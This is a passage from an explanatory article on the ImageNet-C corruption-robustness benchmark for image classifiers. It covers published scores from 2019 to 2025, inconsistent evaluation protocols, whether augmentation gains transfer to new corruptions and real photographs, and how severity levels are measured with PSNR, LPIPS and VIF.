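Developers of large pretrained models also adopted ImageNet-C. These models learn from a very large collection of images, often without labels, before researchers adapt them to particular tasks. Researchers often test the models' quality with a linear probe, in which they freeze the network and train only a simple final layer to classify its outputs. Both *DINOv2* (2023) and its successor *DINOv3* (2025) include an ImageNet-C score from such a probe, alongside tests on sketches, artistic renditions and unusually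 difficult photographs.

OpenCodePapers' *domain generalization on imagenet c* lists published results, with their dates, for the years between. A network's parameters are its adjustable numbers.

| Date | Model | Parameters (millions) | mCE (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | ResNet-50 | 26 | 76.7 | Hendrycks and Dietterich |
| December 2019 | ResNet-50 with AugMix | 26 | 68.4 | Hendrycks and colleagues |
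| June 2020 | ResNet-50 with DeepAugment | 26 | 60.4 | OpenCodePapers |
| November 2021 | MAE (ViT-H) | 632 | 33.8 | OpenCodePapers |
| October 2022 | CAFormer-B36 | 99 | 30.8 | OpenCodePapers |
| April 2023 | DINOv2 (ViT-g) | 1,100 | 28.2 | *DINOv2* |
| August 2025 | DINOv3 (ViT-7B) | 7,000 | 19.6 | *DINOv3* |

This is a large improvement. AlexNet gets about 79% of ImageNet-C images wrong, so an mCE of 19.6% corresponds to an error rate of roughly 15%, not far above DINOv3's 11.6% on clean images.

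Better training methods explain only part of the improvement. On the same list, a combination of two augmentation methods had brought ResNet-50 to 51.3% by the end of 2021 without making the network larger. But every score below 40% belongs to a bigger network, and most of these also learned from far more images. Size makes a large difference even within one family. From the smallest (21 million parameters) to the largest, the four DINOv2 models score 54.4%, 42.7%, 31.5% and 28.2%.

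The score still measured something that clean accuracy did not. *DINOv3* includes three older models with almost the same clean accuracy, between 87.9% and 88.0%. Their mCEs on ImageNet-C are 27.1%, 29.5% and 33.0%, and the largest model, EVA-CLIP, with 18 billion parameters, has the worst. The DINOv3 model is slightly less accurate on clean images than PEcore, a model trained on captioned images (88.4% against 89.3%), but has a better mCE (19.6% against 22.7%).

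Small differences between scores in the series are less reliable than the overall trend, because the set-ups differ. MAE, a model that learns by filling in hidden parts of images, is the clearest case. Its 33.8% comes from a network that its developers retrained in full for ImageNet. *DINOv2* reports 61.4% for an MAE model of the same size with a linear probe. Both figures are valid, but the first would put MAE close behind DINOv2 and the second would put it behind ResNet-50 with DeepAugment.

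Image size also affects the score. The 28.2% for DINOv2 comes from images 224 pixels square. *DINOv3* reports 24.1% for a slightly modified version of DINOv2 tested at 448 pixels. DINOv3 improved on that score by 4.5 points, compared with 8.6 points if the 28.2% in the table is used. ImageNet-C's stored images are 224 pixels square, so testing at a larger size requires either enlarging them or corrupting the original photographs again.

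### One name for several tests

The scores in the table are at least all mCEs. Many recent papers use the ImageNet-C images, or the smaller CIFAR versions, but with a different selection of levels, corruptions or images and a different scoring method.

Researchers who study test-time adaptation usually test at one severity level, most often level 5, where there is the most lost accuracy to recover. *NEO* (2025), for example, tests on ImageNet-C with 50 images from each of 1,000 classes for each of 15 corruptions. The total of 750,000 images is a fifth of the full benchmark, which matches one of the five severity levels for each corruption.

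The order of the images also matters in this field because the model changes as it processes them, whereas an ordinary classifier gives the same answer whatever images came before. *Mint* (2025), which adapts models trained on images and captions, includes one test with each corruption on its own and another with all 15 mixed together. In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran one experiment in which the corruptions followed one another. They mainly studied calibration, which is whether a model that is 80% confident is right 80% of the time.

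Testing at level 5 alone has spread beyond adaptation. *Later Is Better* (2026), a study of networks that discard parts of an image to save computation, uses level 5 on a standard subset of 5,000 images from RobustBench. The study tests on two newer sets of corruptions, but the same procedure would shrink ImageNet-C by the same amount, from 3.75 million images to 75,000.

Using a subset makes the result less precise. With 5,000 images and an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error for each corruption's accuracy is about 1.4 percentage points. *Later Is Better* compares two versions of a network on the same images, which cancels some of this error. Comparing a result with a figure from a different subset would not cancel it.

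Other researchers test several severity levels but not all five. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), which examines pretrained models with up to 7 billion parameters, uses five CIFAR-10-C corruptions at levels 1, 3 and 5.

The number of corruptions varies too. Hendrycks and Dietterich meant their four extra corruptions for tuning, but these come with the benchmark, and some researchers report them with the rest. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports three of the extras, saturation, spatter and Gaussian blur, in the same table as brightness and contrast. AlexNet's accuracy there is 44.3% on saturation and 10.9% on Gaussian blur, so the extras vary in difficulty, and an average over 19 corruptions may be higher or lower than an average over 15. *NEO* states that its CIFAR-10-C test leaves out the four extras.

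Finally, researchers calculate the score in different ways. Many report plain accuracy, as in *Mint* and *Later Is Better*. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, treat ImageNet-C as one of six kinds of attack and estimate an "attack success rate", the share of clean accuracy that a model loses:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{clean}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{clean}}}$$

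The term mCE no longer has a single meaning. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a test for models that answer questions about pictures, uses the original formula with 49 corruptions and a different reference model in place of AlexNet. On one of its two question sets, the best model has an mCE of 62.9%. That score can't be compared with DINOv3's 19.6%, because the task, corruptions and reference model all differ.

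The choice of levels can decide which of two models looks better. Here are the scores of the invented classifiers A and B from the earlier example for several choices of levels, in per cent:

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption error, all five levels (lower is better) | 67 | 67 |
| Accuracy, all five levels | 47 | 47 |
| Share of clean accuracy lost, all five levels (lower is better) | 38 | 38 |
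| Accuracy, level 5 only | 20 | 10 |
| Accuracy, levels 1 to 4 | 54 | 56 |
| Accuracy, levels 1, 3 and 5 | 47 | 48 |

A is twice as accurate as B at level 5, but B is more accurate when level 5 is excluded. Each choice of levels may suit the study that uses it, but these differing choices give researchers back some of the freedom to choose test conditions that the fixed files had removed. Researchers can address this by stating the levels, corruptions and formula they used, and by publishing the separate results so that others can recalculate the average.

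### Different copies of the images

Two researchers can follow the same procedure and still test on different images. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted everyone to download their files, but the version in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, creates the corrupted images on the user's computer from the user's own copy of ImageNet. It fixes the random numbers, so everyone who uses the same version of the program should get the same images, though these may differ from the original files.

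TensorFlow's developers found that their first version differed from the original benchmark in some respects. In their notes for version 3.1.0, they report adding missing corruptions and fixing "crop/resize ordering" and "file encoding". They do not explain either fix, but both details can change the pixels in the test images.

The usual procedure is to shrink a photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels and then cut out the central 224 by 224 pixels. For a photograph 500 pixels wide and 375 high, this keeps 87.5% of the height. Cutting the square directly from the original would keep only 60% of the height, and objects would appear about one and a half times as large. A blur of a given radius would then hide less of each object, and some objects would lie partly outside the picture.

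JPEG compression discards fine detail. Noise consists largely of fine detail, so the quality setting used to save a noisy image affects how much of the noise remains.

TensorFlow's notes give no measure of the effect on scores. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) mentions that researchers had used "slightly different pipelines" for ImageNet-C, also without a figure. But published results allow a rough estimate, because three kinds of ResNet-50 have an mCE both in the AugMix paper and elsewhere:

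| ResNet-50 trained with | Hendrycks and colleagues | Elsewhere | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard images | 80.6 | 76.7 (Hendrycks and Dietterich) | 3.9 |
| Images repainted in artistic styles | 73.3 | 69.3 (Hendrycks and Dietterich) | 4.0 |
| AugMix | 68.4 | 65.3 (OpenCodePapers) | 3.1 |

The two standard networks have the same clean error, 23.9%, so the gap between them appears only on corrupted images. Differences between training runs could explain one such gap, but are less likely to explain three of similar size in the same direction. The three gaps together suggest a cause that the tests had in common, such as the version of the corrupted images. None of the sources gives a cause, so this is an inference, and the networks in the second row also differed slightly in how they were trained.

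A gap of three or four points matters because it is about the size of DINOv3's lead over PEcore. It also changes how large AugMix's improvement appears. AugMix's mCE of 68.4% is 12.2 points better than that of the standard network in the same paper, but only 8.3 points better than the 76.7% that Hendrycks and Dietterich had published for ResNet-50.

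## Gains that depend on which corruptions are tested (2019–2026)

Hendrycks and Dietterich expected a better ImageNet-C score to indicate a general gain in robustness. That holds only if gains on the fifteen test corruptions carry over to other kinds of image damage. Several groups have tested this with new artificial corruptions or real photographs, and found that some gains carry over well and others hardly at all.

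### Training on noise helps with noise and hurts with fog

Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) sorted corruptions by spatial frequency in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. The Fourier transform splits an image into waves of brightness. Broad, low-frequency waves represent gradual changes, such as a sky darkening towards the top, and narrow, high-frequency waves represent edges and texture. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies.

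The researchers subtracted the original image from the corrupted one and measured the frequencies in the difference to see what each corruption changes. Fog and low contrast mainly alter the low frequencies. Gaussian noise alters all frequencies about equally, so it contains far more fine detail than a photograph does. Many blurs remove or change high frequencies.

They then trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures with added Gaussian noise, varying σ at random between 0 and 0.4 on the 0–1 scale. For comparison they used AutoAugment, a mixture of image operations that one of them, Cubuk, had earlier developed with other colleagues and tuned for accuracy on clean images. They removed its brightness and contrast operations because both are test corruptions. They could run only 12 of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. Some of the accuracies, in per cent, averaged over the five levels:

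| Test images | Standard training | Trained on noise | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2 | 74.3 | 77.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 69.6 | 58.0 |
| Impulse noise | 42.1 | 67.9 | 58.3 |
| Glass blur | 41.9 | 52.2 | 50.7 |
| Brightness | 69.8 | 66.9 | 74.1 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 47.4 | 65.3 |
| Contrast | 44.5 | 35.8 | 56.6 |
| Average of 12 corruptions | 50.9 | 57.4 | 58.8 |

Training on noise raised average accuracy by 6.5 points, but accuracy fell by almost 10 points on fog and almost 9 on contrast. Nearly all of the gain came from the three noise corruptions. Averaged over the other nine, accuracy rose by only 0.3 points.

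The two common ways of averaging can even lead to opposite conclusions about whether a method helps. On CIFAR-10-C, Yin and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. It raised average accuracy from 77.3% to 81.0%, but it also raised the mCE, where higher is worse, from 100% to 108%, with the standard network as the baseline. The standard network got 10.0% of foggy images wrong and the adversarially trained one 27.4%, so the corruption error for fog alone was 273%.

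Yin and colleagues argue that the trade-off arises because noise hides fine detail, so a network trained on noise learns to rely on broad patterns, which fog and low contrast damage. Two further experiments support this explanation. When they added waves of one frequency at a time to test images, the noise-trained network did better with high frequencies and worse with the very lowest. A network that received only images with the fine detail filtered out did better under noise and blur but worse under fog and low contrast.

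Frequency is only part of the explanation. Otherwise, training on random noise with the same frequencies as fog should have helped with fog, but it lowered accuracy on level-5 fog from 74.3% to 46.3%. The researchers suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because the low frequencies hold most of a photograph's content.

The trade-off can be avoided. AutoAugment improved accuracy on 11 of the 12 ImageNet-C corruptions, including fog and contrast. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) reports that adding waves of chosen frequencies to the AugMix training method made networks much less sensitive across the whole frequency range.

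Yin and colleagues also trained on all but one of the CIFAR-10-C corruptions and tested on the one left out. Accuracy on shot noise rose from 67.7% to 93.4%. Accuracy on fog rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%, and on brightness it fell slightly. Shot noise probably improved more because the training set still included speckle and impulse noise, which are similar to it, whereas no other corruption closely resembles fog. Three of ImageNet-C's fifteen corruptions are types of noise and four are types of blur, so the benchmark amounts to fewer than fifteen separate tests, and a method that deals with fine detail can improve accuracy on almost half the corruptions at once.

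### Measuring how closely training resembles the test

Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the test corruptions, and most developers of training methods comply by leaving those operations out. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that this may not be enough. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with one type of image operation each, overlaying several altered copies of a picture as AugMix does, and tested them on motion blur, which none had trained on. Networks trained on geometric operations, such as shifting the picture sideways, did much better than a standard network. Several shifted copies laid over one another look a lot like a blur. Networks trained on colour changes did not do much better than the standard one.

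To study this systematically, Mintun and colleagues needed a number for how alike two image operations are. They took a network with ordinary training and read off the values in its last hidden layer, the stage just before it picks a class. Write $\hat f(x)$ for these values on image *x*. An operation *t* then has the description

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\right]$$

which is the average shift that *t* causes in the network's internal picture of an image. Two operations are similar if they cause similar shifts, even when their code has nothing in common.

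A training method usually draws on many operations, so the next step was to compare a whole collection with one corruption. Mintun and colleagues used the distance from the corruption to the nearest member of the collection:

$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}=\min_{a\in A}\left\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\right\|$$

Here *A* is a sample of 100,000 training operations, and the second term averages over random versions of the corruption. They call this the minimal sample distance. They chose the nearest member of *A* over the average because of a small experiment in which they trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur. Error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. A network can apparently learn from rare examples, so one close match helps more than a good match on average.

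They then trained a network on each of the 512 possible combinations of nine basic operations. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 CIFAR-10-C corruptions, meaning that combinations closer to the corruption tended to give lower error. The correlation reached 0.90 for impulse noise. It was between 0.27 and 0.35 for brightness, JPEG compression and pixelation, so distance predicts error only weakly for those three.

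In a further test, they drew a large sample of AugMix's operations and kept only those closest to the test corruptions. Training on about a hundred of these beat the full method, but only by around one percentage point. Training on the most distant operations instead did about five points worse. Broad methods therefore lose little by including many operations irrelevant to a given corruption, provided that a few are close to it.

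### ImageNet-C-bar: ten dissimilar corruptions

If the gain on ImageNet-C comes partly from training augmentations that resemble its corruptions, it should shrink on corruptions unlike those in the benchmark. Mintun and colleagues built a set of such corruptions, ImageNet-C-bar.

They started with 30 new corruptions, adapted from image filters and noise patterns available online, and applied each at ten strengths that left the picture recognisable to a person. From these they assembled 100,000 candidate test sets, each containing ten corruptions at five strengths. A standard network's average error on each set had to be within one percentage point of its error on ImageNet-C, because otherwise a search for unusual corruptions would mostly have found very severe ones.

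For each candidate, the researchers measured how far every corruption lay from its nearest neighbour in ImageNet-C. They ranked the 30 corruptions by how much each added to this distance, repeated the procedure five times, and kept the top ten. These are blue-noise samples, plasma noise, a checkerboard that covers parts of the picture, concentric sine waves, waves of a single frequency, brown noise, Perlin noise, sparkles, inverse sparkles and a refraction effect like light through water. The researchers fixed the selection method before looking at how any special training method performed, so they did not pick corruptions to make a particular one do badly.

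All the networks in the table are ResNet-50s. AugMix, AutoAugment and Stylized-ImageNet (training on pictures repainted in artistic styles) appeared earlier. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the training images. ANT trains on images with noise that a second program learns to make as harmful as possible. DeepAugment passes training images through another network whose calculations are randomly altered. Errors are percentages, and the last two columns show the improvements over standard training, calculated from those errors.

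| Training | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, ImageNet-C-bar | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
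| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method still beat standard training on the new set, but by less than on ImageNet-C. Patch Gaussian, AugMix and ANT score within half a point of one another on ImageNet-C, so a developer comparing those scores could not have known that the three would be up to 4.2 points apart on the new set. They differ there because AugMix kept about 60% of its gain and Patch Gaussian kept only about an eighth.

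Results on the CIFAR-10 version were similar. AugMix's error rose from 11.1% on the old corruptions to 16.0% on the new ones, and Patch Gaussian's rose from 17.0% to 23.8%, while a standard network's was about 27% on both.

Mintun and colleagues checked whether the new set is harder for good networks, even though it is no harder for the standard one. They tested five networks whose robustness comes mainly from their design or from extra training data. Two did slightly worse on the new set, by 1.1 and 0.1 points, and three did better, by 2.3 to 3.4 points. This is good evidence that the close fit between training operations and test corruptions, not the new set's difficulty, explains the lost gains.

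The similarity measure does not explain all the results. Stylized-ImageNet lost two thirds of its gain, although its repainted pictures look nothing like any of the fifteen corruptions. The researchers suggest that it mostly helps with fine-grained damage, which is less common in the new set. Blue-noise samples resemble impulse noise, but they are far apart on the measure. All the training methods improved on blue-noise samples, several by more than 20 points.

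Results on ImageNet-C-bar also depend on which corruptions it includes. Without blue-noise samples and the checkerboard, AutoAugment's and Patch Gaussian's errors would be 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as the 57.4% for standard training. ImageNet-C-bar therefore doesn't measure general robustness any more than ImageNet-C does. Cameras are unlikely to record concentric sine waves, so a poor result on them matters little in itself. Such corruptions are useful for testing whether what a method has learned carries over to other corruptions.

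Mintun and colleagues liken the operations used in training to training data and the corruptions to test data. They argue that, with only about ten operations and fifteen corruptions, developers need one set of corruptions for tuning and another, dissimilar set for the final test. ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions were meant for tuning, but they are too similar to the main fifteen to serve this purpose.

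### Do corruption scores predict accuracy on new photographs?

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) examined whether models that are robust to artificial corruptions are also robust to differences between real image collections. They ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. The artificial conditions included 38 corruptions, including all those in ImageNet-C. The natural ones came from seven datasets of unmodified images, including ImageNetV2, a test set made by repeating ImageNet's original collection process as closely as possible. People are about as accurate on ImageNetV2 as on the original test set, but networks are less accurate.

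Relative mCE corrects for a network's accuracy on clean images by comparing it with AlexNet. Taori and colleagues used many networks for the comparison. They plotted 78 standard ones by their accuracy on the original and the new test sets and fitted a trend β to the points. The effective robustness of a network *f* is its distance above the trend:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

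Here acc₁ is accuracy on the original images and acc₂ is accuracy on the new ones. If standard networks with 76% accuracy on ImageNet typically score 63% on the new set, a specially trained network that scores 76% and 65% has an effective robustness of 2 points.

Among the models outside the standard group, the correlation between effective robustness under corruption and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. For adversarial examples, the correlation was −0.05. Performance on some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted results on new datasets better than the average across corruptions did. But networks trained on brightness changes or blur were not noticeably more robust on those datasets, so the link is probably not causal.

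The only approach that helped on several natural datasets was training on far more varied images, and it did not always work. On ImageNetV2, it reduced the accuracy loss from 8.6 to 7.5 points in the best case Taori and colleagues discuss. Large web collections may also already contain corrupted images.

These small gains also limit the conclusions that the correlation supports. If hardly any model rises above the trend on ImageNetV2, a corruption score has little variation to predict. ImageNetV2 also consists of ordinary photographs, not blurred or foggy ones. The result is therefore strong evidence against treating a corruption score as a measure of robustness to every kind of change, but much weaker evidence about whether performance on simulated blur predicts performance on real blur.

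### Blurred photographs, cartoons and French shops

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) tested that second question in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They collected 1,000 photographs by searching Flickr for the names of 100 ImageNet classes together with the word "blurry". They also assembled three more datasets. ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, toys, cartoons and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. StreetView StoreFronts tests whether a network trained on North American street images can still recognise types of business when the country, year or camera changes. DeepFashion Remixed varies the size, viewpoint, zoom and visibility of clothes.

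Their results for ResNet-50 can be compared across the tests. All figures except mCE are error rates in per cent. "More data" means first training on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many labelled images.

| Training | ImageNet-C, mCE | Simulated blur | Real blur | ImageNet-R | Shops in France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7 | 65 | 58.7 | 63.9 | 56.7 |
| Speckle noise | 68.3 | 62 | 56.9 | 62.1 | 57.4 |
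| Artistic styles | 69.3 | 61 | 56.7 | 58.5 | 59.3 |
| More data | 65.8 | 59 | 54.8 | 62.8 | not tested |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 54 | 54.4 | 58.9 | 55.4 |
| DeepAugment | 60.4 | 55 | 54.2 | 57.8 | 59.1 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 45 | 51.7 | 53.2 | not tested |

Every method that lowered the error on simulated blur also lowered it on real blur, and the methods rank in nearly the same order on both. Adversarial training, which is not in the table, made both errors much worse. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-C is "a controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness", and *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) repeats the conclusion word for word.

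For blur, the table supports the researchers on the direction of the gains but not on their size. DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error by 20 points on simulated blur and by 7 on real blur. AugMix beat training on more data by 5 points on simulated blur but by only 0.4 points on real blur. With 1,000 photographs, each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the two methods are effectively tied on real blur. The researchers collected no comparable photographs with noise, fog or compression, so the claim about real corruptions in general rests on blur alone.

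In the other columns, how much each method helped depended on the type of change. More data and AugMix gave almost the same mCE, but AugMix had a much lower error on ImageNet-R. On French shops, where the buildings look different, DeepAugment did worse than standard training even though its mCE was 16 points lower, and the best method gained 1.3 points. On the clothing dataset, no method did much better than its accuracy on ordinary test images would predict.

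The two papers' measurements are compatible, although Taori and colleagues found "little to no transfer" to natural changes and Hendrycks and colleagues found clear examples of it. When Taori and colleagues tested ImageNet-R, they too found that DeepAugment with AugMix had substantial effective robustness, 11.2 points. To explain the difference in transfer, Mintun and colleagues propose that a gain on artificial corruptions carries over to real images when the real change is similar to the artificial one. They did not measure this on real photographs, but it fits the results for blur and for French shops.

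### Photographing the same pictures again

New photographs differ from old ones in many ways at once. To avoid this, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, took pictures with a real camera in a controlled setting and varied the lighting and camera settings. The 202,000 images in their dataset, ImageNet-ES, are degraded as the camera takes them, whereas ImageNet-C uses code to alter finished image files. Baek and colleagues found that adding these lighting and camera variations to the usual training operations made a model more robust on both datasets, which suggests that the two tests overlap.

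In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ImageNet-ES and a related set of photographed prints to test whether artificial corruptions can predict which images classifiers will get wrong when a camera captures them. Because physical tests are slow and expensive, such predictions would help researchers choose which images to test first.

They took 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each with 54 recaptures from a screen and 162 from prints. They applied nine of ImageNet-C's corruptions to the originals at levels 2 and 4, making 18 corrupted copies of each. For each of 44 classifiers, they kept the pictures it classified correctly when clean and averaged the probability it gave the right class over the 18 copies. They predicted failure on the pictures with the lowest averages. The main results use half of the 1,000 pictures.

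They then counted how many of the real failures were among the 20% of pictures with the highest predicted risk. Choosing 20% of the pictures at random would find about 20% of the failures. The figures are for mild recaptures, defined as those on which the classifiers' average accuracy was at least 40%.

| Basis of the prediction | Failures found, screen (%) | Failures found, prints (%) |
|---|---|---|
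| Confidence on the clean picture | 57.8 | 35.7 |
| 18 small shifts, rotations, zooms and similar changes | 59.6 | 36.6 |
| Nine corruptions at level 2 | 65.8 | 41.6 |
| Nine corruptions at level 4 | 66.9 | 46.1 |
| All 18 corrupted copies | 67.2 | 44.9 |

Corruptions gave better predictions than clean confidence for all 44 classifiers. They worked because they revealed something about the individual picture beyond its class. Most of the predictive power disappeared when Wei and colleagues gave each picture the score of another picture of the same class.

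Level 4 alone gave better predictions than level 2, and on prints it also outperformed the two levels combined, so adding a milder level can make a prediction worse. Moving from level 2 to level 4 improved the prediction for eight of the nine corruptions on prints but for only five on screens. Wei and colleagues describe the levels as nominal conditions, not calibrated measures of physical strength. They also caution that the corruptions caused more errors than the shifts and rotations did, so the corruptions' advantage might come from their strength as well as their type.

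On extreme print recaptures, the ranking separated classifiers' failures from their successes at close to chance level. It scored 0.51 on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect), compared with 0.80 on mild prints. Classifiers failed on 96% of the extreme recaptures whose clean versions they had classified correctly.

Wei and colleagues also predicted each classifier's overall accuracy on mild recaptures. Predictions from accuracy on clean pictures alone were off by an average of 4.9 points for screens and 6.6 for prints. Adding accuracy and confidence figures from corrupted pictures reduced the average error to 2.7 and 3.0 points. Corruption results can therefore help predict accuracy on camera images, at least when the object and composition stay the same and only the capture changes. ImageNetV2 differs because it contains new photographs of new objects.

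### Isolating a cause or forecasting accuracy

Defenders of artificial corruptions can reply that these tests are mainly meant to isolate causes, rather than to forecast. A corruption changes one property of an image and leaves the object, background and correct label as they were, so any fall in accuracy is due to the corruption. Hendrycks and colleagues complain that many real datasets change the time, camera and location together, so the cause of a drop in accuracy is unclear. Despite their doubts, Taori and colleagues call artificial changes a good starting point because they are precisely defined and easy to apply to any image. They add that their findings are not a reason to stop studying common corruptions.

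Real images can also isolate causes. StreetView StoreFronts varies the country, year or camera separately, and ImageNet-ES varies light and camera settings under controlled conditions. But both datasets took a large effort to collect. Synthetic corruptions have a considerable advantage for a first diagnosis because anyone can add fog to 50,000 existing photographs with a few lines of code.

The reply works for the fifteen separate results but not for the average. A network's error under fog shows how well it handles simulated fog, whether or not that predicts anything else. The mCE combines the results for all fifteen corruptions, so it doesn't show how a network handles any one of them. It is useful only if it indicates robustness more broadly, which these studies call into question. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, someone who needed a network for foggy conditions and chose by average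 accuracy would have picked the noise-trained ResNet-50, which was almost 10 points less accurate on simulated fog than the standard one.

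## What a severity level stands for (2022–2026)

An ImageNet-C score depends on each corruption's type and strength. Numbered severity levels set the strength, but the damage at a given level varies between corruptions, and between images under the same corruption. Since 2022, several groups have measured these differences and looked for better ways to set the levels.

### The same setting on different images

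At level 3 of the brightness corruption, the ImageNet-C code adds 0.3 to an image's brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 and cuts off anything above 1. In a dim photograph, values between 0.1 and 0.4 rise to between 0.4 and 0.7, so all the detail survives and may even be easier to see. In a bright photograph with values between 0.6 and 0.9, everything above 0.7 becomes 1, and the differences in brightness between those areas are lost. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) uses brightening to argue that a test should measure severity by the change in the image instead of the number in the code.

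Averaging over 50,000 images smooths out such differences, but the average mixes images that the corruption ruined with images that it barely changed. It also depends on the collection, so a set of night-time photographs would give a different result at the same five settings.

### Measuring the levels

Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured the five levels of 19 ImageNet-C-style corruptions. They used photographs from COCO, a standard collection for object detection, and compared each corrupted image with its original in three ways:

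- PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) is based on the average squared difference between pixel values. It is in decibels, and higher means more similar. A fall of 10 decibels means ten times the squared difference.
- SSIM (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small regions, and equals 1 for identical images.
- LPIPS compares the two images' values inside a trained neural network, and higher means more different.

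Some of their PSNR figures, in decibels:

| Corruption | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 28.1 | 27.2 | 26.7 | 25.5 | 24.4 |
| Glass blur | 23.5 | 23.7 | 20.9 | 21.3 | 20.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 22.3 | 19.0 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| Brightness | 21.7 | 16.0 | 12.9 | 10.8 | 9.4 |
| Elastic transformation | 14.4 | 12.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 18.2 |
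| Frost | 12.4 | 10.6 | 9.7 | 10.3 | 9.8 |

At level 3, frost and JPEG compression are 17 decibels apart, roughly a fifty-fold difference in squared error. JPEG compression at its harshest level changes the pixels less than Gaussian noise at its mildest.

The levels are not always in order either. Glass blur and frost are slightly weaker at level 4 than at level 3. Elastic transformation is stronger at levels 1 and 2 than at any later level, because the code skews the whole image strongly only at those two levels. The order can depend on the measure. Under LPIPS, elastic transformation is still out of order, but glass blur and frost get steadily stronger from level 1 to level 5.

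Equal steps in a corruption's parameter do not change the image by equal amounts. The contrast corruption keeps 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the original contrast at levels 1 to 4. Over these three equal steps, perceptual distance (LPIPS) rises by 0.07, then 0.10, then 0.15. The step to level 5, from 10% to 5%, is half as large but still adds 0.11.

Becker and colleagues also found that two functions with the same name can differ at the same severity level. The ImageNet-C code and a set of distortions that other researchers built to study perceived image quality both include "Gaussian blur", but their levels do not match. Designers of image-quality tests want steps that people can tell apart, while ImageNet-C is meant to stress a classifier. At the same level number, the ImageNet-C-style corruptions generally did more harm to an object detector.

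The paper's taxonomy sorts corruptions by how they look and by whether they arise in the environment, the lens and sensor, the camera's processing software, or later transmission or system faults. Out-of-focus blur, motion blur and smoothing by the camera's software can look alike, but they become stronger for different reasons. Out-of-focus blur depends on the aperture and the distance to the subject, while motion blur depends on movement during the exposure, so a single scale for "blur" would hide these differences.

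Becker and colleagues keep the existing severity levels, so that old results remain comparable, and publish the measured strength beside each one. They do not propose a universal scale of severity. They call the measures descriptive rather than predictive, since a PSNR of 15 decibels gives the size of the change but not the number of objects a program will miss.

### Visual Information Fidelity

PSNR treats every squared difference alike, although people notice some differences more than others. Hu and colleagues instead used Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), an older measure from research on image quality. VIF estimates how much of the information that a person could take from the original image is still available in the corrupted one:

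$$\mathrm{VIF}=\frac{\text{information a viewer can extract from the corrupted image}}{\text{information a viewer can extract from the original}}$$

To calculate it, a program splits both images into components of different sizes and positions. It treats the corruption of each component as a weakening of the original signal plus added noise. It then adds a little more noise to both images to represent the limits of human vision.

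The calculation is easiest to follow for a single component. Let *s*² be the strength (variance) of the original signal, *g* the factor by which the corruption scales it, *n* the variance of the noise that the corruption adds, and *v* the variance of the noise in the viewer's own vision. In this simplified case,

$$\mathrm{VIF}=\frac{\log_2\left(1+\dfrac{g^2s^2}{n+v}\right)}{\log_2\left(1+\dfrac{s^2}{v}\right)}$$

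If *s*² = 15 and *v* = 1, an uncorrupted image has *g* = 1, *n* = 0 and a VIF of 1. Adding noise with a variance of 4 lowers VIF to 0.5. Raising the variance to 14 lowers it only to 0.25, so the first noise added has the largest effect. Doubling the signal without adding noise raises VIF to about 1.5, because the detail is easier to see.

The visual change between an original *x* and a corrupted copy *x*′ is then

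$$\Delta_v(x,x')=\max\big(0,\;1-\mathrm{VIF}(x,x')\big)$$

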